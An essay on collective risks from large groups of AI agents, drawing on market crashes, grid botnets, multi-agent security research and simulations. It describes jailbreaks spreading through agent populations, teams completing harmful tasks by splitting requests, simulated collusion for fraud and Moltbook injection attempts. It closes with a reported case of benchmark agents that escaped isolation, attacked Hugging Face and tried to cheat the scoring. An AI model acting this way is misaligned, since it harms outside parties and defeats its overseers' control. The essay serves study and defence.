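On 23 April 2013, a single false input moved the market without anyone having to interfere with a trading program. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, and then quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, puts the brief drop in the value of the S&P 500 at more than $136 billion. Most of that value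 came back, and the lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom.

It is less clear how far computers were responsible. Gambini's article attributes the event to algorithms that scan online content, mainly because it happened so fast. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) says it was likely that many firms' computers had "read" the tweet, but unlikely that they had started the fall. Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013) simply describes panic selling. People may well have sold first and programs may then have reacted to the falling price, in which case most of those programs didn't need to process the tweet.

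On either account, the tweet meets the test for a collective attack. If traders had come across it one at a time over several weeks, each would have had time to check it, and their sales would have had little effect among millions of others. The harm depended on many traders trusting the same source within the same few minutes. AI agents that follow one news feed could do the same. The market recovered quickly partly because people could easily confirm that the White House was intact, and then had no reason to keep selling.

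### Household devices and the power grid

A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. In the Americas, its current alternates 60 times a second, and a sudden rise in demand lowers that frequency. Generators normally produce more power to restore it. If the frequency moves too far from 60, they disconnect to avoid damage, which leaves the remaining generators with a larger shortage. A transmission line that carries too much current also switches off, and its load moves to other lines, much as in Motter and Lai's model.

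Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) concluded from simulations in *BlackIoT* that a botnet of high-wattage household devices, such as heaters and air conditioners, could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. Most of the damage would come from grid equipment that the attacker had never accessed.

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) reached a much milder conclusion in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* after simulating a large North American regional grid and its protective equipment. The conditions from the earlier work caused no blackout. Stronger versions could split the grid into separate islands or force some controlled power cuts, but a system-wide blackout, which would take days to reverse, looked very difficult to cause.

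The difference arises mainly because the earlier simulation of grid frequency left out a safeguard. When the frequency drops too low, automatic equipment disconnects selected blocks of customers, though not hospitals, before the generators start to disconnect themselves. Some neighbourhoods lose power so that the rest of the grid can keep running. Motter's defence for abstract networks works on the same principle. Timing also matters, because an overloaded line doesn't switch off instantly, and a simulation that removes it at once produces failures that a real grid might have time to avoid.

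Huang and colleagues have the better argument here. Their simulation was larger and more realistic, and it could reproduce the chain of events the earlier one predicted while also showing what would interrupt it. A model that omits a system's own safeguards overstates the risk, often badly. The same caution applies to Motter and Lai, who ran their model on a map of the western US grid and found that losing one heavily loaded node could disconnect more than half of it. US law requires grid operators to be able to keep supplying customers after losing any single component, such as a line or generator. That requirement doesn't flatly contradict the finding, since a node on the map can contain several components, and the western grid did suffer a cascade in 1996. But the model sends electricity along the shortest path, which real electricity doesn't follow, and it doesn't include operators disconnecting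 some customers to save the rest.

Adding safeguards to a model won't always make its results more reassuring. A generator that disconnects itself is following a safety rule, as were the trading firms that stopped buying, and both can pass the problem on to others. The outcome depends on which safeguard acts first. In the grid, controlled power cuts are supposed to come before generators disconnect, but nobody had set such an order for the stock market in 2010.

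The dispute over the grid continues. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) question whether the existing protections would always be enough against a better-informed attacker. Cardenas was also one of the three researchers behind the reassuring 2019 study. The Princeton group that gave the original warning has also worked on defences. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes ways to set each generator's output in advance so that a sudden change in demand either overloads no lines or causes only overloads that operators can clear quickly.

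## The argument from botnets and fleets to AI agents

The operators of power grids and stock exchanges have learned that machines which work well alone can do damage together. Hammond and colleagues expect developers of AI agents to face the same problem. In their view, DDoS attacks foreshadow the need for "multi-agent security", which deals with threats that arise when many agents interact. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, turn the idea into a research field with its own list of threats. The argument they share can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

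1. Groups of simple machines can do harm that no single member can.
2. People and companies are deploying AI agents in large, connected numbers.
3. These agents share what made the earlier groups dangerous: they can act at the same time, they have a common design, and they react to one another.
4. They can also adapt to what they find and divide up a task, which hijacked cameras can't do.

Therefore, checking each agent alone is not enough to show that a group of them is safe.

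Botnets put the first premise beyond doubt, but the other premises are less secure.

### Swarms and cascades as types of attack

A swarm attack gets its force from many coordinated agents instead of one strong one. Hammond and colleagues point out that DDoS attacks succeed by breaking the assumption that any one sender has limited bandwidth, and they suspect that a similar assumption about AI will fail. Developers often treat an agent as safe because it has limited access or skill, but several such agents could each gather harmless pieces of information that become sensitive once combined. Hammond and colleagues also describe attacks that depend on a mixture of abilities instead of numbers, and cite early experimental evidence that two models can together complete harmful tasks that neither would complete alone.

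In a cascading security failure, an attack on one part of a network spreads to the rest. The report cites Motter and Lai's model of rerouted traffic and adds that a faulty or compromised agent may be hard to locate in a large group.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list swarm attacks and cascade attacks among ten categories of threat. Their central claim is that security is "non-compositional", meaning that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They also note that a swarm could cause harm without an attacker, if a coordinating agent with a legitimate goal directed many others to the same service and overloaded it, much as a flash crowd does. They therefore want investigators to ask where the intent came from. If a person ordered the harm, the remedy may be to control who can use the agents, but if it came from a badly specified goal, someone has to change the goal.

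Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe many of the threats in their taxonomy as possible in principle but not yet widely observed, so a threat's inclusion is not evidence that it has happened. They argue that it is better to design defences while the systems are still taking shape than to patch them after a disaster. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

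### Ten million personal agents

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as "still relatively rare", and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Individual agents are now common. One of the largest deployments is Muse, a personal agent from Meta that can browse the web, send emails and book travel. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up between 8 September and 21 October 2026. A quarter of them use it daily, so about 2.5 million agents are active each day. That is a little below the number of devices in the four botnets that police disrupted in March.

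The figures come from Meta's chief executive, who was speaking to investors and had a strong incentive to make the product sound popular. But the market research company Sensor Tower had published a matching estimate earlier that week, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

Companies are deploying agents too. Microsoft (2026) says that organisations have registered more than 50 million of them since May in Agent 365, its system for keeping track of agents. This number is harder to interpret, because a registered agent may be idle or do one trivial job, and the total doesn't show how many ever interact with each other.

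It is therefore well established that there are large numbers of agents, but only partly established that they are connected. Muse mostly visits websites built for people, so two Muse agents usually affect each other only through something they both use, such as a shop's remaining stock. But Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for consumers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

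Muse has already produced one small collective effect. In its first week, purchases were so much higher than expected that Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. Each purchase was presumably ordinary, and only the total caused a problem. The problem was harmless and easy to fix, but nobody could have predicted it from watching one agent make a purchase.

### How alike do agents have to be?

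Common design has the strongest support of the three dangerous features. Developers spread the very high cost of training a leading model over as many copies as they can, because each copy costs almost nothing to make. Hammond and colleagues see this as a basic reason to expect large populations of similar agents. They warn that agents trained in the same way may fail in the same way, and that seemingly independent companies often rely on the same tools and suppliers.

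One could object that copies of the same model may respond differently to the same command, whereas identical cameras will do the same thing. Each personal agent has its own user, instructions and email history, and language models usually have some randomness in their output.

This is true, but a very slight similarity is enough to matter in a large group. Suppose each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of visiting a particular service in a given minute. The correlation ρ measures how far any two of them tend to do so together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match. The variance of the number of visits is

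*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With a million agents and *p* = 0.001, the service gets 1,000 visits a minute on average. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 32, so capacity for 1,100 visits a minute is almost always enough. If ρ is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160. The average is still 1,000, but most minutes are quiet and occasionally several thousand agents arrive at once. No test of a single agent could reveal this difference, because correlation is a property of pairs. Nobody has published a measured value of ρ for agents like Muse, so the calculation shows only how little correlation would be needed to produce such surges.

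Speed makes simultaneous action more damaging. Suppose 20,000 people are waiting for concert tickets to go on sale. If each person reloads the page once a minute, the site receives about 333 requests a second. If each has an agent that checks once a second, it receives 20,000, twice the capacity of the server in the earlier example. Every agent is doing what its owner wants, and nobody has attacked the site. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social processes work only because of physical limits on how many people take part and how much each can do. For example, a complaints office relies on most unhappy customers not making the effort to write.

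Mutual reaction has the weakest support so far. Trading programs clearly react to one another, as they did in the 2010 flash crash, but most personal agents deal mainly with ordinary websites and so have little opportunity to do the same. This part of the argument will be much stronger if direct contact between agents becomes routine.

### Faster and cheaper attacks, but few new ones

Unlike botnets, which follow fixed instructions, AI agents can change their approach when something fails. Hammond and colleagues expect this to make attacks by groups of agents faster and harder to stop than those by botnets or teams of human hackers.

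The best recent evidence on how attackers use agents comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attackers used agent software designed for security testing. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found these agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched more exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale.

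However, none of the weaknesses the agents exploited was new, and the NCSC said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future software might be stealthier.

This supports the claim that agents adapt, since they learned from their failures. It offers much less support for the claim that groups of agents do something new. Most of the attacks seem to fail the test for a collective attack, because an organisation that loses its data would lose just as much if it were the only victim. The same was true of the password-stealing worm. The attacks could pass the test if so many organisations needed help in the same week that there weren't enough specialists. Each victim's delay would then depend on the number of other victims, just as the delay for each Waymo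 car depended on the number of other cars needing help during the San Francisco power cut.

A week later the NCSC sounded more alarmed in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This followed a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, in which two models solved the hardest hacking exercise the institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

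The two statements are compatible. The November post describes what attackers had been doing, often with cheap models, and the December one describes what stronger models can do in a test. They suggest that "nothing novel" was accurate for the autumn of 2026 but may not stay accurate for long. Still, the December result is about the skill of models, which any evaluation of a single system ought to detect. It may even slightly weaken the argument about groups, because an attacker has less need for a team if one agent can do the whole job.

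### Why agents are harder to turn into a weapon than cameras

Cost is one obstacle. A hijacked camera costs an attacker almost nothing to run, because its owner pays for the electricity and the connection, whereas AI agents need expensive computers. Osmonbekov describes Muse as costly to run and reports that Meta's capital spending reached almost $35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, driven by AI servers, data centres and networks. Using such agents to flood a website would be a waste, because simple requests from ordinary devices fill the server's queue just as well. For attacks that need only volume, botnets of household devices will probably remain the better tool.

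The cost matters less when each action requires some judgement. Hammond and colleagues mention deceptive messages tailored to each recipient, and brigading, in which groups of people or bots work together to vote down or obstruct harmless content on social media. A camera can't hold a conversation, so an expensive agent may be worth the money. The cost is also likely to fall. Сизов reports that Meta expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold. Finally, an attacker who misleads other people's agents doesn't pay for them, just as the people who sent the Moscow taxis to Kutuzovsky Prospekt didn't own any taxis.

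Oversight by the provider is a more serious obstacle. Most personal agents run on the servers of the company that offers them, and that company can monitor their use and cut off an account. No company had that power over the cameras in the Mirai botnet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has analysed how high-risk users try to misuse them in cyberattacks. It found that the techniques these users asked for distinguished the most dangerous of them from the rest.

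That signal may fade, as Anthropic expects it to become harder to judge users by their requests once AI-assisted techniques are more common. The difference will then lie in the "scaffolding", the surrounding code that lets a model carry out a long series of steps. Attackers can keep this code on their own computers, so the provider may see only a stream of separate requests. Privacy also limits oversight. Сизов reports that Meta plans a version of Muse in which even Meta can't view users' content. The company could presumably still see which accounts were active and shut them down, but it would have less evidence for deciding which ones to shut down.

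Central control has another drawback. If one company can stop ten million agents, a faulty update or an intruder with the right access might stop or misdirect them too. Having a single operator didn't prevent the mass stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan.

Providers have no control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Uren (2026) argued in a June newsletter that these models had closed the gap with the leading ones, and that it was no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The gap has not quite closed, as the best open models are still some months behind, but attackers evidently find them good enough. The NCSC's November post mentions both cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to hosted ones. A reseller stands between the provider and the real customer, so cutting off one account may do little to identify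 the people behind it.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which isn't possible with a camera. These refusals help, but they aren't reliable everywhere. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike as saying that the safeguards on older models "are easy to overcome" and that attackers can start a new session and try again. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On a hosted service, each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice, but the provider can't monitor a model running on the attacker's own machine.

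Even a perfect refusal rate would not prevent every collective attack, because a model can refuse a request only if something about it looks wrong. An agent asked to check whether concert tickets are on sale has no reason to refuse, and much of the harm in a collective attack can come from equally innocent acts.

The remaining obstacle is coordination. If every agent in a group has to consult every other, *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. Misunderstandings and duplicated work can cancel out the benefit of a larger team. Hammond and colleagues count miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, as one of three basic ways multi-agent systems fail. An attacker can avoid most of these links by giving orders from one central point, as botnet operators do. The police can then seize that point, whereas a group without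 a centre is harder to shut down but also harder to direct.

This is a good objection to the claim that swarms of agents will soon carry out elaborate joint operations, but it doesn't apply to simpler kinds of group harm, such as overloads and common-cause failures, which need little or no coordination.

### Groups that are safer than their members

A group of agents can also be more robust than one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe systems in which some agents have overlapping roles, so one can catch or override another's mistake. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, which repairs security flaws in software, has a separate agent that criticises each proposed repair before a person reviews it.

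A simple vote shows how much this can help. Suppose an agent gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If three agents make independent errors and the majority decides, the group is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and with five agents the figure falls to 0.9%. If instead half of each agent's errors are shared, because 5% of questions fool every copy of the model, three agents are wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring the figure below 5%. Voting then gives no protection against an attacker who can find the questions that fool every copy.

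A shared design therefore limits the benefits of a group as well as adding to its dangers. A group of different models should do better, provided they make different mistakes. Defenders may also gain less from agents than attackers do. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on.

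### Is it enough to check each agent?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act according to the preferences and values of the person or organisation it works for. Hammond and colleagues argue that solving it for every agent would not make a group safe. Agents that faithfully serve owners with conflicting interests may end up in conflict themselves. They also cite theoretical work on how even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous outcomes. This work concerns what is possible and doesn't show how often such outcomes would occur. But milder cases are familiar. In the flash crash, for example, trading firms made the fall worse by withdrawing from the market, although withdrawing was prudent for each firm.

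Testing a single agent can miss how far a false message will spread through a network. In a simple model, the message misleads an agent 10% of the time, and each misled agent passes it on to five others. Each misled agent then misleads 0.5 others on average, so the average total is 1/(1 − 0.5), or two agents, including the first. With twenty contacts each, every misled agent misleads two others on average, and the message can keep spreading until it runs short of new agents to reach. A laboratory test of one agent would give the same score in both cases, because the agents are equally gullible.

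Individual checks still help in this model. If developers reduce the 10% to 4%, each misled agent in the busier network misleads only 0.8 others, and the outbreak stays at about five agents on average. The threshold is 5%, or one divided by the number of contacts. A developer therefore needs information about the network to work out how resistant to being misled each agent must be. Real networks are more complicated, because contacts overlap and some agents are easier to fool than others.

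This conclusion follows from the agents being numerous, similar and in contact with one another. It doesn't depend on their being clever or dividing up a task, so it would hold even if sophisticated swarms never appeared. It is also fairly modest, since it would apply equally to networked thermostats. The more alarming idea that intelligent agents will make swarm attacks far worse than botnets depends on agents adapting and dividing up work, and there is still little evidence of this outside laboratories.

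For some harms, a strict enough limit on each agent would make tests of the group almost unnecessary, but whoever sets the limit has to know how many agents there will be. If each agent can make at most one request a minute, ten thousand agents together can make at most about 167 requests a second, however they behave. Ten million agents under the same limit could make almost 167,000 a second, nearly seventeen times what the server in the earlier example can answer. No company can find out how many agents there will be in total by testing its own.

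## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers have observed groups of anywhere from a handful of agents to a million, usually to study one kind of group effect at a time. Most of these groups consisted of copies of a single model in a simulated setting, so the results are better evidence of what a group can do than of how often it happens.

### Harmful content that spreads by itself

The largest of these experiments, and one of the oldest, is *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). It simulated up to a million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images as well as text. Each agent kept an album of images it had recently seen. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one member of each pair chose an image from its album and asked the other about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album. The researchers gave one agent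 an image designed to make the model behave harmfully, and did not intervene again. Within 27 to 31 rounds, almost every agent was behaving harmfully.

This is a cascade, and it follows the mathematics of an epidemic. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, then

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

Here β is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it asks the question. The formula halves β because each agent asks in only half of its chats. γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for example because newer images push it out of the album. If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. Otherwise the image dies out. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three-quarters of the agents would end up carrying the image, but raising γ to 0.4 would make it die out. As with the false message in the previous section,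 the image spreads only if each carrier passes it to more than one other agent, on average, before losing it.

A large population gives little protection, because the number of rounds the image takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. If carriers always passed the image on and never lost it, reaching a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

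The set-up made it easy for the image to spread. One image worked on every agent because they all ran on the same model, and random pairing left no isolated groups. The image also stayed the same when an agent passed it on, whereas agents usually reword the text they pass on. Later evidence suggests that this difference matters. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) studied a forum for AI agents and found that the characteristics of an opening post faded quickly down a chain of replies. They lost half their strength within 0.58 replies if a human had probably prompted the post, and within 0.72 if not. At those rates, 30% to 38% of their strength would remain after one reply and 9% to 15% after two.

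Rapid spread alone doesn't make an attack collective. If each affected agent only gives harmful answers to its own user, the damage is a sum of separate harms, as with the worm that steals passwords. The attack would be collective if the agents then did something harmful together, but Gu and colleagues didn't study that.

### How many agents it takes to change a convention

A convention is an arbitrary choice that works because everyone makes the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models form conventions without a leader. The researchers had pairs of agents play the naming game, in which each agent picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. The agents remember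 only their last five games and don't know that they belong to a larger group. In groups of 24 with ten names to choose from, all four models settled on a single name, three of them by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

The groups developed preferences that single agents did not show at first. A Llama 3.1 agent choosing between the letters Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is indistinguishable from chance. By its third move, it picked M about 56% of the time, because it reacted differently to the same mix of wins and losses depending on which letter had won. Over many games, this small bias was enough to shift the group towards M.

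The researchers then added "committed" agents, which always gave the rival name. Once the share of committed agents passed a threshold, all the other agents switched to that name. The threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. A well-known experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. These percentages are coarse because the groups were small. The 2% was one agent in a group of 48, and the 67% was 16 agents out of 24, which is a majority. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less popular name without any committed agents.

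The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention depends on both the old convention and the new one, so a developer can't measure a single tipping point and rely on it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) compared many pairs of conventions in groups built on four open-weight models. In a DeepSeek population, 3% of agents, if committed, were enough to replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A convention that resists a direct challenge can sometimes be replaced if the group first adopts an intermediate one, but fewer than a tenth of the routes with one intermediate step lowered the total share of committed agents required.

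These experiments let any agent meet any other, but real agents deal with some partners far more than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents on different networks. Running a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they used tables that give the probability of each choice for every possible state of an agent's memory. Some of the same researchers had extracted these tables from four models for an earlier study. The table below shows the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn the preferred word in a population of 10,000.

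| Model | Any agent can meet any other | Each agent has four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% |

Fixed partners made the Phi-4 population much easier to tip and the Llama population harder, so a test in which all agents mix freely can make a population look either more or less resistant than it would be with fixed partners. The position of the committed agents mattered even more. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. Individual cases varied widely. In 15 cases there was no stable convention to overturn, while in 27 others at least 95% of the population had to be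 committed.

A group's preference is emergent in the sense that it comes from interactions between agents, so a developer who tests one agent only on its first move will miss it. But in a game this simple, a developer can predict the preference by simulation, using a table of how that agent responds to every possible memory and knowledge of who meets whom.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may simply have learned about the naming game from their training data. The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that groups don't always settle on the same name, which is hard to explain by memory alone. This answers the objection well for which name wins, but less well for why the groups agree at all, because a model that recognises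 the game may also know that its players usually converge. The effect could still be harmful even if the objection is right, because deployed agents would have the same training. But the objection makes it risky to assume that agents doing other tasks, such as negotiating over prices, would behave as they do in a famous game.

The agents in the game also had nothing at stake beyond agreement. An agent whose owner would lose money under a new convention would have a reason to resist it, but none of these agents had such a reason.

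### The same model in different teams

An arrangement of agents can be unsafe even if none of them is hostile. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to single agents and to teams built from the same model. They compared 13 arrangements on tasks that involved using a web browser, writing code or operating a desktop computer. In a star arrangement, a coordinator gives pieces of the work to specialists. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and in a mesh the agents talk to one another directly. The table shows how many of the harmful tasks GPT-4o completed.

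| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain with four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh with four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Most teams were more dangerous than a single agent, but no arrangement was the safest everywhere. The star was the most dangerous arrangement for browsing but the safest team for code. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On the desktop, the single agent completed two harmful tasks and the teams completed between four and seven. The mesh's apparent advantage in the browser is three tasks out of a hundred. But the differences for the star in the browser and the chain on code are much too large to be due to chance.

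The highest browser figure, 38%, came from a star with only two specialists. That team also completed 40 of 42 ordinary tasks, compared with 39 for the single agent, so a performance test would not have revealed the problem.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to the way a team divides a request. A specialist that receives one small instruction may have no reason to refuse it, and the coordinator may divide up the work without asking whether the whole is harmful. In Riedl and Rosas's terms, the evidence of harm becomes synergistic, visible only to someone who has all the pieces. In the browser tests, agents in the mesh could see the full goal and refused more often, which fits this explanation. So does the finding that a coordinator with a single helper, which doesn't split the work among specialists, completed only 5% of the harmful browser tasks. The team gains a joint ability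 through division of labour, but partly by losing a safeguard that each member has. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, had already found that individually safe models can be unsafe in combination.

Better safety training reduced the problem considerably. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the code tasks, while the open-weight model Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% to 40% under the two-specialist star. Letting agents see each other's work consistently helped in only one of six combinations of team and task, and made things worse in two.

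The study covers only a malicious user, and the teams had no separate monitor or filter. Companies often add such safeguards, so the percentages don't measure how often commercial products fail.

### Groups told to deceive

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, studied deliberate cooperation. They simulated a social network of 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious agents, both run mainly on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The malicious agents had instructions to spread misinformation and, in a second simulation, tried to profit from fraud in an online marketplace. In some runs a leader gave them tasks, while in others each agent decided what to do by watching the rest. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and counted only the reactions of ordinary users, such as likes, reposts and purchases.

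Groups without a leader did more damage in both settings. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the leader making the agents behave alike, while independent agents tried a wider range of things. The work was also easy to do in parallel, because an agent can promote a false story without waiting for another to finish. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that coordination is an obstacle for groups of agents. The leader was also a small model, and a more capable one might have directed the group better.

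The evidence for a threshold in the number of malicious agents is less clear. The paper's introduction describes a "phase transition", in which a single malicious agent reduced misinformation and more than ten increased it sharply. But the detailed results describe a steady rise from 1 to 100 agents, with each additional agent contributing less once the group had reached a moderate size. This looks more like the agents' effects adding up than a threshold.

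The evidence that the agents helped one another is better. When the researchers stopped them from sharing what they had learned, the group did less harm and adapted less well, so some of the damage depended on interaction between agents and not just on the number of accounts. The agents also changed their tactics after the simulated platform labelled their posts or banned other members of the group.

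A later simulation, *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), examined how malicious agents come to collaborate on financial fraud. In both studies the agents were malicious from the start, so the results show how such agents work together but not whether ordinary ones would turn to fraud. The victims were also simulated, and a "like" from a small language model is weak evidence that a person would have believed the story.

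### Copies, scripts and older models

The same simplifications recur across these experiments, some more serious than others. One is the use of identical agents, which is fairly realistic for one company's product but less so for a marketplace where agents from many companies meet. Even there, different models may add less variety than one would hope. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that behaviours shared by different models can expose many unconnected agents to the same attacker at once, which is a common-cause failure.

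The age of the models is a bigger problem, because LLaVA-1.5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5-7B are far behind current systems. Hagag and colleagues' results suggest that newer models refuse more reliably, so the older experiments may overstate how easily a group starts to behave harmfully. But newer models are also better at planning and teamwork, so the same experiments may understate how much harm a group can do once it starts.

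In most of the studies, the researchers also told the agents to misbehave or scripted their behaviour in advance. In the naming game, for example, the committed agents were programmed to stick to one name. This is reasonable in a study of attacks, because an attacker would do the same, but it leaves open how often a harmful group would form without an attacker.

Finally, a simulated society can differ from a real one in ways that are hard to detect from inside the simulation. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology" and cites assessments that found inconsistent and biased behaviour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also points to gaps in the evidence on how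 groups of agents fail. Observations of agents outside controlled experiments are therefore especially valuable, even when they are messy.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, the forum that Li studied, opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. Sign-ups are a poor measure of how many independent agents there were. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found only about 17,000 human accounts behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. A later analysis, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), covered about 185,000 active agents, which had produced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

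Some of the agents appeared to found a religion, invent a private language and declare hostility to humanity. Li tried to work out how much of this came from people. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so regular posting suggests that an agent is running by itself, while irregular posting suggests that somebody is prompting it. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

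The exact percentages are uncertain. An agent may post irregularly for technical reasons, and Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional wording, didn't match the timing. Li takes this to mean that the signs measure different things, but it could also mean that one of them is unreliable. The best check came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The irregular posters came back first. This shows that their owners were paying attention, but not that they had prompted the posts.

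The evidence that the agents had little influence on one another is firmer. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents rarely commented back. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) describes other studies with similar results, in which nearly all active agents became connected within a day but mostly broadcast instead of conversing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found many of the statistical patterns of human forums. These findings are compatible, because a few posts can attract most of the attention without much conversation.

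Moltbook also had plenty of hostile material. One study classed 27% of a sample of 44,000 posts as harmful, and another found attempts to slip instructions to other agents in 2.6% of content. These figures measure exposure, not how many agents obeyed. In the clearest case of coordination, which was crude, four accounts produced 32% of all comments in Li's data. Their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. This was aggregation by a few very busy accounts, and a botnet of ordinary scripts could have done the same.

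### Twelve hundred agents that found one another

Much stronger evidence of agents working together comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat.

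Unlike the agents in Ren and colleagues' simulation, these agents had no instructions to form a group or attack an outside company. Their shared design seems to have helped bring them together. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and many had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. Copies with the same problem looked for a workaround in the same place, where they noticed one another.

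The group then divided the work. According to Wijk and colleagues, it reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the benchmark but gave the others useful information. This is consistent with Riedl and Rosas's rule about clones, because these agents weren't behaving identically. They ran on the same model but had different tasks, histories and remaining budgets, so they could contribute different things.

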